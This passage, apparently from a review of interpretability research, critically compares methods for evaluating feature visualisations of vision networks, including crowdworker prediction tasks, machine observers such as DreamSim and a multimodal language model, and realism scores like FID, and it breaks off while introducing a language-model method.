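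The 2017 method's 87.3% is much higher than the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues measured, but the two experiments used different units and photographs, so we can't conclude that the method's images are more informative for ResNet-50. Görgün and colleagues also report no result for people who saw no reference images, so we can't tell how much the images helped. They added little if people could have scored 80% without them, but a great deal if people would have scored only 50%.

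Görgün and colleagues report no result for natural exemplars, and *Sparks of Explainability* lists none among the conditions of its MACO test. Both studies compare newer synthetic images with older ones, so they don't show whether the newer images help people as much as photographs do. Comparing VITAL with photographs would also be unusual, because its search matches statistics of real images that activate the unit strongly. If people did well with VITAL, this could be partly because its images preserve accompanying features, such as branches, that also make natural exemplars helpful in the photograph task. Görgün and colleagues try to suppress such features by weighting activations according to their relevance to the unit. An occlusion test could show whether this helps people predict what a unit responds to, if it included VITAL images with and without the weighting, natural exemplars and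 a group without reference images.

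## Comparing whole models with human and machine observers

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested a few dozen units of a single network, so they can't show whether some networks are easier to understand than others. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the photograph task to nine image classifiers to find out whether larger networks or more training data make units easier to understand. They had reason to expect both effects, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger networks have more units, which reduces the need to represent several features in each one.

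### Nine networks with 84 units each

The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million. Another was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Earlier work had found that such training improves feature visualisations.

Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each network. They chose a layer first and then a unit within it, so that later layers, which usually contain more units, would not dominate the sample. Thirty crowdworkers judged each unit with each kind of reference image, and the share of correct answers is the unit's interpretability score. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

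With 30 answers, a score of 80% for a single unit has a margin of about 15 percentage points (two standard errors). Averaging over 84 units reduces the margin for a network to about 3 points if scores vary between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, as they did in a pilot study. The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of 10 points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice.

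With natural exemplars, all nine networks scored around 80%, and few of the differences between them were statistically significant. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs scored lower. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was unrelated to its score. Scale therefore brought no large improvement, at least up to 89 million parameters, although the study could have missed a difference of a few points.

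Synthetic images were less helpful than natural exemplars in all seven networks tested with both. The averages with synthetic images were roughly between 55% and 75% and tended to be lower for more accurate classifiers. The ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples did significantly better than the ordinary one, but natural exemplars were still far more helpful. The two vision transformers are missing from this comparison because the usual search produced no coherent images for them. An adapted method produced coherent images, but only by adding so much noise that it amounted to a random search.

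People's confidence also predicted their accuracy less reliably with synthetic images. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when people saw natural exemplars, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images.

GoogLeNet may have had an advantage, because researchers had developed the usual search settings on it. For every unit, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the number of steps and the weight of the term that makes the unit's images differ from one another. They could not revisit all the other choices in the method.

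### Harder photographs

These scores apply to query photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50, using less extreme query photographs but still taking the reference images from the extremes. At medium difficulty, the strongly activating query photograph came from the 99th percentile, which means that 1% of photographs activate the unit even more. Accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with synthetic images. Natural exemplars were even less helpful at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

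The harder test would be unfair if photographs at the 95th percentile activated the unit for a different reason from the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units had a single peak and smooth tails, so the two sets of images probably belong to the same kind of response. But a distribution with a single peak can have more than one cause. Oikarinen and Weng found a channel that responds to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, and its distribution could be smooth too. In that case the low scores would be accurate, because images of a unit's strongest responses don't show what causes its weaker ones.

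### What human judgements cost

Testing 5,000 units with 30 judgements each takes 150,000 judgements for one kind of reference image. In the 2023 experiment, each crowdworker completed 40 real trials for $2.79, at a target wage of $15 an hour. At those rates, the larger test would need 3,750 people, about 700 hours of work and about $10,500 in pay.

The real cost would probably be higher. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that rate, about 12 cents per response, 150,000 responses would cost $18,000. The extra cost probably comes from platform fees and pay for answers that fail the quality checks. Comparing synthetic images with natural exemplars would double the cost, and a researcher who improved her visualisation method would have to pay again to test the new images.

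### A program in place of the participant

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the crowdworkers with a program that measures image similarity using DreamSim, a function whose developers adjusted it to match people's judgements of which images look alike. DreamSim converts each image into a vector and measures the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

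For each of the two query photographs, the program computes the average similarity to the nine strongly activating reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones. Let Δ₊ be this difference for the photograph that really does activate the unit more, and Δ₋ the difference for the other photograph. The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

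and α determines how strongly the probability responds to differences in similarity. The average of p over 20 pairs of photographs is the unit's machine interpretability score.

Suppose a channel responds to birds and the query photographs show a heron and a lorry. The heron's average similarity is 0.45 to the strongly activating images and 0.25 to the weakly activating ones, so Δ₊ is 0.20. The lorry's averages are 0.25 and 0.30, so Δ₋ is −0.05, and Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.25. The paper gives α as 0.16. Multiplying the difference by α would limit p to about 0.66, because the difference can be at most 4 for cosine similarities. The published scores are much higher, so the program presumably divides by 0.16 instead, which makes p about 0.83 in this example.

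Zimmermann and colleagues chose α using 5% of the units that people had judged in 2023 and compared the program's scores with the human scores. They also tried two older similarity functions, DISTS and LPIPS:

| Similarity function | Correlation with human scores across networks | Correlation across single units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |

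The middle column is a weak test despite its high correlations, because LPIPS does as well as DreamSim there but much worse on single units. The correlations across networks are calculated from only 14 averages. Some of these come from networks tested in several settings, presumably including the harder photographs. Those photographs lower both the human and the machine scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

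The correlation of 0.80 across single units is much stronger evidence. The researchers estimated by simulation that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because human scores based on about 30 answers are noisy.

They also tested the program's predictions on units that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to judge them. Human scores were highest for the first group and lowest for the second, with randomly chosen units in between. The machine scores averaged 0.99 for the first group and about 0.6 for the second, and the human averages were close to these values.

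All of this evidence concerns natural exemplars. For synthetic images, Zimmermann and colleagues report only the correlation across networks, which is 0.95. A measure can match people's averages for networks and still be unreliable for single units, as LPIPS is. The program may accurately predict how well people do with a particular synthetic image, but the paper doesn't establish this, and the new experiment with 236 people used only photographs.

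The program takes less than an hour per network on one graphics processor, so the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They write that the same test with people would cost over a billion dollars, although 30 responses per unit at 12 cents each would come to about $250 million. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. This relationship had not appeared for natural exemplars in the nine networks tested in 2023.

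A high score doesn't mean that a unit does anything useful. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because its units responded to colours. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

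### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) question whether 50% is the right baseline for the photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range and kept the weakly activating ones. Participants had almost no information about what activates the unit, yet they chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They presumably worked by elimination, using the weakly activating images.

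In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The order reverses when the new baselines are subtracted, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own. Colin and colleagues present this as a warning against raw scores. The warning is justified, but the new order is uncertain, since both scores and both baselines have margins of 2 to 3 points. It also depends on the method of correction. If each network's gain is divided by the largest gain possible, the two are nearly level, at 57.5% (23/40) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (26.4/46.4) for ViT-B/32.

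Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no wrong photograph to rule out. They compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data to serve as a basis for many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images and text.

The units were sparse autoencoder features from the end of each network. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to the classification, giving 545 to 1,305 different features per network. Each feature's explanation consisted of a synthetic image made with MACO, nine natural exemplars, and heat maps showing where the feature was active in them.

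In the localisation task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. A heat map of the photograph served as the answer key. Let p be the share of the map's pixels whose values don't exceed the value at the clicked spot, and p_μ the same share for the map's mean value. The score is

- 0.5 · p/p_μ if p is below p_μ
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

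For example, if the mean exceeds 70% of the pixels, a click at the 91% level scores 0.85 and a click at the 35% level scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues call this scoring chance-anchored, because a click on a spot with the mean value always scores 0.5. However, random clicks don't average 0.5 unless the mean is also the median. In the example, the 70% of random clicks that fall below the mean average 0.25 and the rest average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.40. The average is lower still for a feature that is active only in one small area, which makes the scale somewhat strict towards networks with such features.

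A more serious problem is that people don't click at random. Someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object might still do well, because the researchers selected features that mattered for classifying the photograph. The researchers report no scores for people who saw no explanation.

In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence. Colin and colleagues used another network, a version of CLIP, to measure how well each description matched the relevant parts of the nine natural exemplars, a measure they call plausibility. They also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Of about 440 participants in the two tasks, 377 passed the checks, and the analysis covers about 13,400 of their responses.

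| Network | Localisation (%) | Same clicks, other heat maps (%) | Plausibility (chance 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
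| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on localisation, plausibility and agreement. The size of ViT-B's lead is less certain, because its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 when the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method. The smaller supervised network fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP in that test. The plausibility result is more reliable, since both supervised networks stayed ahead when the researchers scored plausibility with six other image-and-text models. But the study included only one supervised network of matching size, so it can't show whether supervised training generally produces clearer features.

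People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for localisation and agreement. Evidently, people can find a network's features clear and still misjudge where those features are active.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because none of their correlations between the two was significant. The lack of a significant correlation across six networks is weak evidence for this. The correlation between localisation and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, similar to the one Zimmermann and colleagues found with their program across 835 networks. The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features' activations were within an image (rank correlation 0.91 with localisation). People probably find it easier to identify a feature that is active on a headlight than one that is active across half the street.

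The experiment provides little evidence about feature visualisation itself. Participants saw the synthetic image, the natural exemplars and the heat maps together, so nobody can tell how much the synthetic image contributed.

### A language model as the observer

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave the prediction task to GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The model received an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature and predicted which of two photographs activates the feature more. The network under study represented the photographs in each pair similarly, but one activated the feature much more strongly than the other. General resemblance therefore helped less than in the tests with extreme photographs.

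Gu and colleagues excluded features that were active on more than 0.1% of images or active largely in the background, then randomly selected 1,000 of the remaining features, with five pairs of photographs for each. The features came from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and the photographs came from two collections of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet.

The study introduces a new kind of explanation called a reconstruction. The researchers take the network's internal representation of a photograph and change the activation of one feature from z to γz, which means adding (γ − 1) · z · d to the representation, where d is the feature's direction. A decoder, a network that turns representations back into images, then produces an image from the result. Comparing images with the feature reduced and increased shows what the feature changes. The photographs that strongly activated one feature showed birds with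 pale tails, but the pose or the prominence of the tail could also have mattered. In the reconstructions, increasing the feature turned the tail feathers white.

Unlike feature visualisation, this method starts from a photograph and doesn't search for the maximum activation. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each kind of evidence. The column for birds and cars shows the plain average of six results.

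| Evidence shown to GPT-5.6-Terra | Birds and cars | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 60.6 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top exemplars | 64.6 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top exemplars and reconstructions | 66.1 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top exemplars and low-activation examples | 70.6 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 72.0 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the text descriptions from the top exemplars. It did better with the exemplars than with its own descriptions in every setting, so the descriptions lost some useful information.

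Low-activation examples helped most, adding 6 points on birds and cars and about 2 on ImageNet. GPT-5.6-Terra may have used them to rule out one of the two photographs, as people did in Colin and colleagues' control experiment, although this should be harder when the photographs look alike.

Reconstructions raised accuracy by about 1.5 points on birds and cars. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, they lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4% when added to the top exemplars, and from 76.9% to 76.2% when low-activation examples were also included. If each percentage is based on 5,000 pairs, its margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the first drop is probably real but the second may be due to chance. SigLIP 2's gains of about half a point on ImageNet may also be due to chance.

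Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the task easier without reconstructions. That could explain a small gain but not a loss of 3 points. Another possible reason is that the reconstructions are sometimes wrong. In a separate check, editing a single feature moved that feature's activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. A picture meant to show more of a feature may therefore show no more of it, or even less.

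### The unit and the explanation

An interpretability score depends on both the unit and the explanation. Suppose two units each score 60% with synthetic images, but the first scores 90% with natural exemplars while the second still scores 60%. People can evidently learn to recognise what activates the first unit, so its synthetic images are a poor explanation. The second unit may not respond to any pattern that people could recognise, or it may respond to one that neither kind of image conveys.

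In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared each unit's score with natural exemplars to its score with synthetic images. The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general trend. Their 2024 paper therefore states that the machine score is not a general property of a unit, because it depends on the explanation method. It suggests combining the scores from several methods. The highest score would be a reasonable lower bound on how well people could understand the unit.

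A researcher can find out which explanation is better by keeping the units fixed and changing the explanation. The comparisons between synthetic images and natural exemplars do this, as does Gu and colleagues' table. Comparing networks is harder, because the same method may suit one network better than another. The 2023 result shows only that strongly activating photographs are no more helpful for the newer networks than for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the newer networks might be interpretable with a method that nobody has found yet.

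A score without any explanation is also necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By this measure, synthetic images had a utility of only 7 points in the 2021 occlusion task (67% minus 60%). Colin and colleagues' control experiment measured only what the strongly activating photographs added, because participants still had the weakly activating images. For ResNet-50, the strongly activating photographs added 23 points. Gu and colleagues' table has no row for predictions without an explanation, so it shows which evidence helped more but not how much the text descriptions or top exemplars helped compared with no explanation.

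### What a machine observer shows about people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared DreamSim's scores with people's answers, which is why the scores are informative about people. The close match also raises doubts about what the human scores measure. DreamSim only averages similarities, without working out what the unit detects, yet it predicts people's scores for single units almost as well as the noise in those scores allows. People may therefore have succeeded largely by noticing which photograph looked more like the reference images. The match doesn't prove this, since two observers can find the same units difficult for different reasons. But this explanation would fit the results of the occlusion task, where resemblance was no help and people scored much lower.

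GPT-5.6-Terra's results are harder to interpret because Gu and colleagues' main experiments had no human participants. The results show that the images contain information this model can use. A person might miss a slight difference in plumage that the model detects, or notice a change in a reconstruction that the model overlooks. The five kinds of evidence could also rank differently for people, especially where the gaps are only 1 or 2 points.

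Earlier attempts to replace human participants give reason for caution. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic measures of explanation quality with experiments on people and concluded that the measures did not represent what matters to people. DreamSim has a much better record, but only on photographs and the units of ordinary image classifiers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also ran user studies to check its computed measures, one of which estimates how easily people can see a common theme in a unit's example images.

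The score can also stop matching human judgements once researchers optimise for it. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that their measure will help train more interpretable networks, but they warn that a network could score highly while people still fail to understand it. For example, training might produce units whose top photographs all share a colour, which would raise the similarity scores without making the network's decisions clearer.

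Checking a machine observer on a new kind of explanation can be inexpensive. Collecting 30 judgements on each of 100 features would cost about $360 at 12 cents per judgement. Testing all five kinds of evidence in Gu and colleagues' table would cost about $1,800, and adding a group with no explanation would cost another $360.

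## Scores computed without an observer

Some researchers leave out the prediction task and compute a score directly from the synthetic image, such as its distance from the nearest photograph. These scores take so little computation that a researcher can recompute them after every change to her method. Fel and colleagues proposed three of them in 2023 to test MACO, and described them as the first attempt to evaluate feature visualisation methods systematically. All three need a class label, so they work only for a classifier's output units.

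### Plausibility, FID and transferability

The plausibility score is the distance between a synthetic image x and the nearest photograph y of the same class:

plausibility(x) = min over y of ‖h(x) − h(y)‖

Here h(x) is the list of activations that x produces in the network's intermediate layers. A lower score is better.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) relies on a separate network, Inception v3, which turns each image into a list of features. If the photographs' features have mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and the synthetic images' features have mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g, then

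FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^{1/2})

With a single feature, this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature measures furriness, and photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Pictures that average 6 with the same standard deviation have an FID of 1. Pictures that average 5 but vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.5, have an FID of 2.25. A low FID therefore requires both a realistic average and a realistic amount of variety.

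Transferability is the share of synthetic images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. It penalises speckle that affects only the network the image was made for. But it also penalises images that accurately show a cue which that network uses and other classifiers don't, such as a collar for recognising dogs.

Fel and colleagues scored 500 visualisations from each of three networks. They compared MACO with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method and with an older search that adjusts pixels directly. The transferability column shows the average result across six other classifiers.

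| Network | Plausibility: MACO / 2017 method / pixel search | FID: MACO / 2017 method / pixel search | Transferability (%): MACO / 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 / 1815 / 1866 | 231 / 250 / 247 | 81 / 40 |
| ViT | 1097 / 1817 / 1920 | 242 / 258 / 269 | 64 / 40 |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 / 1837 / 1933 | 313 / 318 / 346 | 91 / 38 |

MACO comes first in every comparison, but by very different margins. On ResNetV2 its plausibility distance is 32% smaller than the 2017 method's, while its FID is only 2% smaller. Which network MACO suits best also depends on the score. Its images for ResNetV2 have the worst FID of the three sets but the best transferability.

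Researchers developed FID for image generators, and papers on image generation document several of its weaknesses. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) warns that FID scores on different datasets may not be comparable, and that FID is sensitive to changes people can't see, such as traces of image compression. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) points out that FID treats the features as Gaussian and is biased in finite samples. That paper compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, twenty times as many as Fel and colleagues had. The bias should affect all methods similarly when the sets are the same size, but Fel and colleagues give no margin of error, which makes a difference of 2% hard to interpret.

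According to *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026), FID is also closely tied to ImageNet's object categories, because it relies on a network trained to recognise objects. FID may therefore work better for pictures of "dog" units than for pictures of units that respond to textures. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) cites a large study of human preferences that found no strong relationship between metrics such as FID and people's ability to tell fake images from real ones.

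*Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) still uses FID to score images optimised for activation. It also uses the cosine similarity between each photograph and its optimised version to measure how well the photograph's other features survive.

### Where MACO's advantage comes from

To find out which parts of MACO matter, Fel and colleagues removed them one after another and scored the results on FlexiViT. They also recorded the class unit's activation.

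| Version | Plausibility | FID | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| No transparency mask | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| No mask or random crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| No mask, crops or added noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| 2017 method | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| 2017 method without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without its random crops, MACO scores worse than the 2017 method on both plausibility and FID, so fixing the frequency magnitudes, the method's main idea, doesn't explain its advantage by itself. The 2017 method used a different set of ten transformations, and using the same transformations for both methods would have made the comparison more informative. The absolute values of the plausibility score also mean little, since MACO scores 572 on FlexiViT here and 1,473 in the main comparison.

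The table also illustrates the conflict between high activation and realism that Zhou and colleagues describe. Both methods reach their highest activation in the version with the worst plausibility and FID.

The occlusion experiment on MACO involved 174 people and 19 output classes, such as peacock and broccoli. In a pilot study, Fel and colleagues placed one of the two squares where it left the activation highest, as Zimmermann and colleagues had done. This square usually covered background, and people who saw no visualisations answered correctly in 83% of trials. Fel and colleagues therefore moved the square in the main experiment to another object or to a different part of the same object.

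MACO's images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the transparency mask and 2.5 without it, compared with no pictures. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 75% of the time with the masked images and 79% with the unmasked ones. The 2017 method's images multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise the same person's accuracy to about 66%, but this effect was not statistically significant.

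The experiment supports the three scores' ranking of MACO above the 2017 method. This is limited support for the scores, because two unrelated measures would rank two methods the same way half the time. The transparency mask also improved the plausibility score without helping people, who if anything did slightly worse with it.

### What a random photograph would score

A method that ignored the network and returned a random photograph of each output unit's class would probably beat MACO on all three scores. Any photograph that belonged to the reference collection would have a plausibility distance of zero. A large enough set of these photographs would have an FID close to zero, and other classifiers would recognise most of them.

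It would also return the same photographs for every network. If one classifier recognises huskies by their faces and another by the snow behind them, a random husky photograph is an equally good "explanation" of both. A faithful picture for the second classifier might show only snow and would probably score worse than the photograph.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network, and that a picture may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature. That departure would lower the picture's score. They also excluded methods that use generative models, because these "inevitably" score better on FID and plausibility. The exclusion is sensible, but it implies that a method can improve its scores with knowledge of photographs alone.

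The objection applies to photographs chosen without regard to the unit. The natural exemplars in Borowski and colleagues' experiments were also photographs, but the researchers selected them by how strongly they activated the channel, and these photographs helped people predict its responses. Realism scores can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of photograph.

### VITAL

VITAL, the distribution-matching method by Görgün and colleagues, optimises synthetic images to resemble photographs. For a class unit, it takes 50 random photographs of the class and records each channel's activations at different positions. It sorts the values for each photograph and averages the sorted lists across photographs. It also sorts the synthetic image's activations, and the search then reduces the squared differences between the two lists.

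Suppose a channel's sorted activations at three positions are 0, 2 and 3 for the photographs and 0, 1 and 9 for the synthetic image. The average squared difference is (0 + 1 + 36)/3, or about 12.3, and most of it comes from the value of 9. Under activation maximisation, that value would have raised the image's score. Since the lists are sorted, the search controls how strong the activations are but not where they occur.

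Görgün and colleagues compared methods on five networks, with three images for each class. Accuracy is the share of images that the visualised network assigns to the right class. CLIP accuracy is the share that a version of CLIP assigns to the right class by matching images with descriptions such as "a photo of a [class name]". Each cell gives the results for MACO, the 2017 method and VITAL, in that order.

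| Network | Accuracy (%) | FID with ResNet-50's features | FID with the network's own features | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29 / 21 / 100 | 361 / 422 / 59 | 361 / 422 / 59 | 13 / 7 / 67 |
| ConvNeXt | 66 / 60 / 100 | 370 / 454 / 89 | 63 / 60 / 4 | 7 / 3 / 64 |
| DenseNet121 | 9 / 16 / 100 | 419 / 410 / 79 | 1.8 / 1.6 / 0.3 | 9 / 5 / 59 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44 / 25 / 100 | 372 / 448 / 128 | 947 / 991 / 126 | 4 / 2 / 68 |
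| ViT-L-32 | 25 / 17 / 90 | 281 / 332 / 174 | 2319 / 1983 / 147 | 18 / 10 / 56 |

VITAL scores far better than the other two methods in every cell. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective, so a low FID is expected. CLIP accuracy is a more independent test because CLIP played no part in producing the images. But images that resemble the class score higher on it, as the results for real photographs confirm. CLIP recognised 65% to 71% of the photographs that the networks had classified correctly, about the same as for VITAL and far more than for the other methods.

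The choice of features can change whether MACO or the 2017 method scores better. MACO has the better FID on four of the five networks when FID is computed with ResNet-50's features, but on only two when computed with each network's own features.

VITAL and DeepInversion both have high accuracy, with DeepInversion reaching 100% on ResNet-50, but accuracy is a poor measure of image quality. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to VITAL's references, accuracy on ResNet-50 stayed at 99.9%. The images had clearly changed, since FID rose from 59 to 113 and CLIP accuracy fell from 67% to 47%. The test also shows that a VITAL image depends on the photographs the researcher supplies as well as on the network.

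MACO did much worse in Görgün and colleagues' tests than in the 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues, where a DenseNet recognised 66% to 93% of the MACO images made for other networks. Görgün and colleagues found that DenseNet121 recognised only 9% of the MACO images made for DenseNet121 itself. The two teams used different image sizes and software, so at least one of the comparisons probably depends heavily on such settings. Görgün and colleagues also tried MACO at 1024 × 1024 pixels instead of 224 × 224. They found the larger images easier to read, but accuracy on ResNet-50 dropped from 29% to 2%, and FID and CLIP accuracy also got worse.

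### Hidden units and user ratings

For units inside ResNet-50, where no class label is available, Görgün and colleagues borrowed two measures that Kopf and colleagues had designed for textual descriptions. They compared each unit's activations for its synthetic images with those for the 50 photographs that activate it most. The first measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from the 50. The second is the difference between the average activations, which is positive when the synthetic images activate the unit more on average.

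| Method | AUC | Difference in activation |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 2017 method | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |

These are averages over 90 units. They are surprising because the 2017 method and MACO are designed to maximise activation, yet their images activate the units less than the photographs do. The synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did not fall short in this way. Those experiments used a different network and settings, and either search here may have stopped far from the maximum. Whatever the reason, these images do not meet the minimum requirement of strong activation.

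Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well a picture reflects a class name, to rate how well pictures of a hidden unit match the photographs that activate it, and to describe a class picture in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. For the third, they used a language-processing network to measure how close each description came to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'.

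A random photograph of the class would presumably do well in the first and third tasks, because both are judged against the class name. The second task is closer to a test of the unit, but in it people judge whether the picture resembles images like those VITAL imitated. The separate experiment with 42 people is better evidence because participants had to predict the unit's response.

VITAL's relevance weighting shows how realism and faithfulness can conflict. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to class units as well, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe a trade-off between a picture of the whole mushroom, which people understand easily, and one that follows the model's reasoning more exactly.

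### The activation-similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues compare activations in the layers before the unit being visualised. They argue that if a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate much the same earlier units as those photographs do. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when a layer's activations fall in a similar order for both images.

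For each layer, let S_same be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, S_diff the average between photographs of different classes, and S_vis the average between a visualisation and photographs of its class. The normalised similarity is

s = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

The score is 1 when the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of unrelated things do. For example, if S_same is 0.50, S_diff is 0.20 and S_vis is 0.26 in some middle layer, the score is (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 0.2. If S_vis is 0.41 in a later layer with the same baselines, the score is 0.7.

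Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to class units of GoogLeNet, using the 2017 method. Comparing every pair of ImageNet validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled ten classes with ten visualisations each. The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. In these layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations about as different from those of cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity increased only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same overall result.

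They conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that visualisations and natural images may differ in low-level features, such as colours and edges, but expect similar activity in the layers that respond to parts of objects. The rise in similarity in the last third of the layers is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the search maximises the class unit. Activity in layers close to that unit should therefore resemble the response to the class even if it gets there by another route.

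It is less clear whether a faithful picture has to pass this check. Photographs of cats often also show sofas, carpets and soft indoor light. A picture that shows only what raises the "cat" score would omit these, and each omission would count against it. A fairer version of the check might weight each earlier unit by its effect on the class score, much as VITAL weights activations by relevance.

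Differences in position may also lower the score. The largest layer in the check has 802,816 values, which corresponds to 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, so the correlation depends on where in the image each channel responds. A visualisation that repeats a cat's eye across the whole picture could activate the right channels in the wrong places. Comparing each channel's average over positions would show how much position affects the score.

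These objections could explain a moderately low score, but they don't easily explain a score near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects. A picture that shows what a unit detects should activate at least some of the same units as photographs of the same thing. The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence that the 2017 method's images for GoogLeNet differ from photographs in more than background and layout. However, the test covered only one method, one network and ten classes.

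Passing this sanity check would prove less than failing it, because a random photograph of the class scores about 1 by definition. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the check for every new visualisation method. VITAL might pass mainly because it matches activations in earlier layers directly.

### Activation ratio and rank in language models

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) applies feature visualisation to a language model. Text is made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the search has to replace whole tokens and check whether the activation rises, whereas it can change pixels in small steps. ADAPT builds several groups of starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then replaces tokens in these prompts, choosing some replacements with the gradient and others with the model's predictions.

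Cardoso and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They scored each prompt against the dataset texts that activate the feature most:

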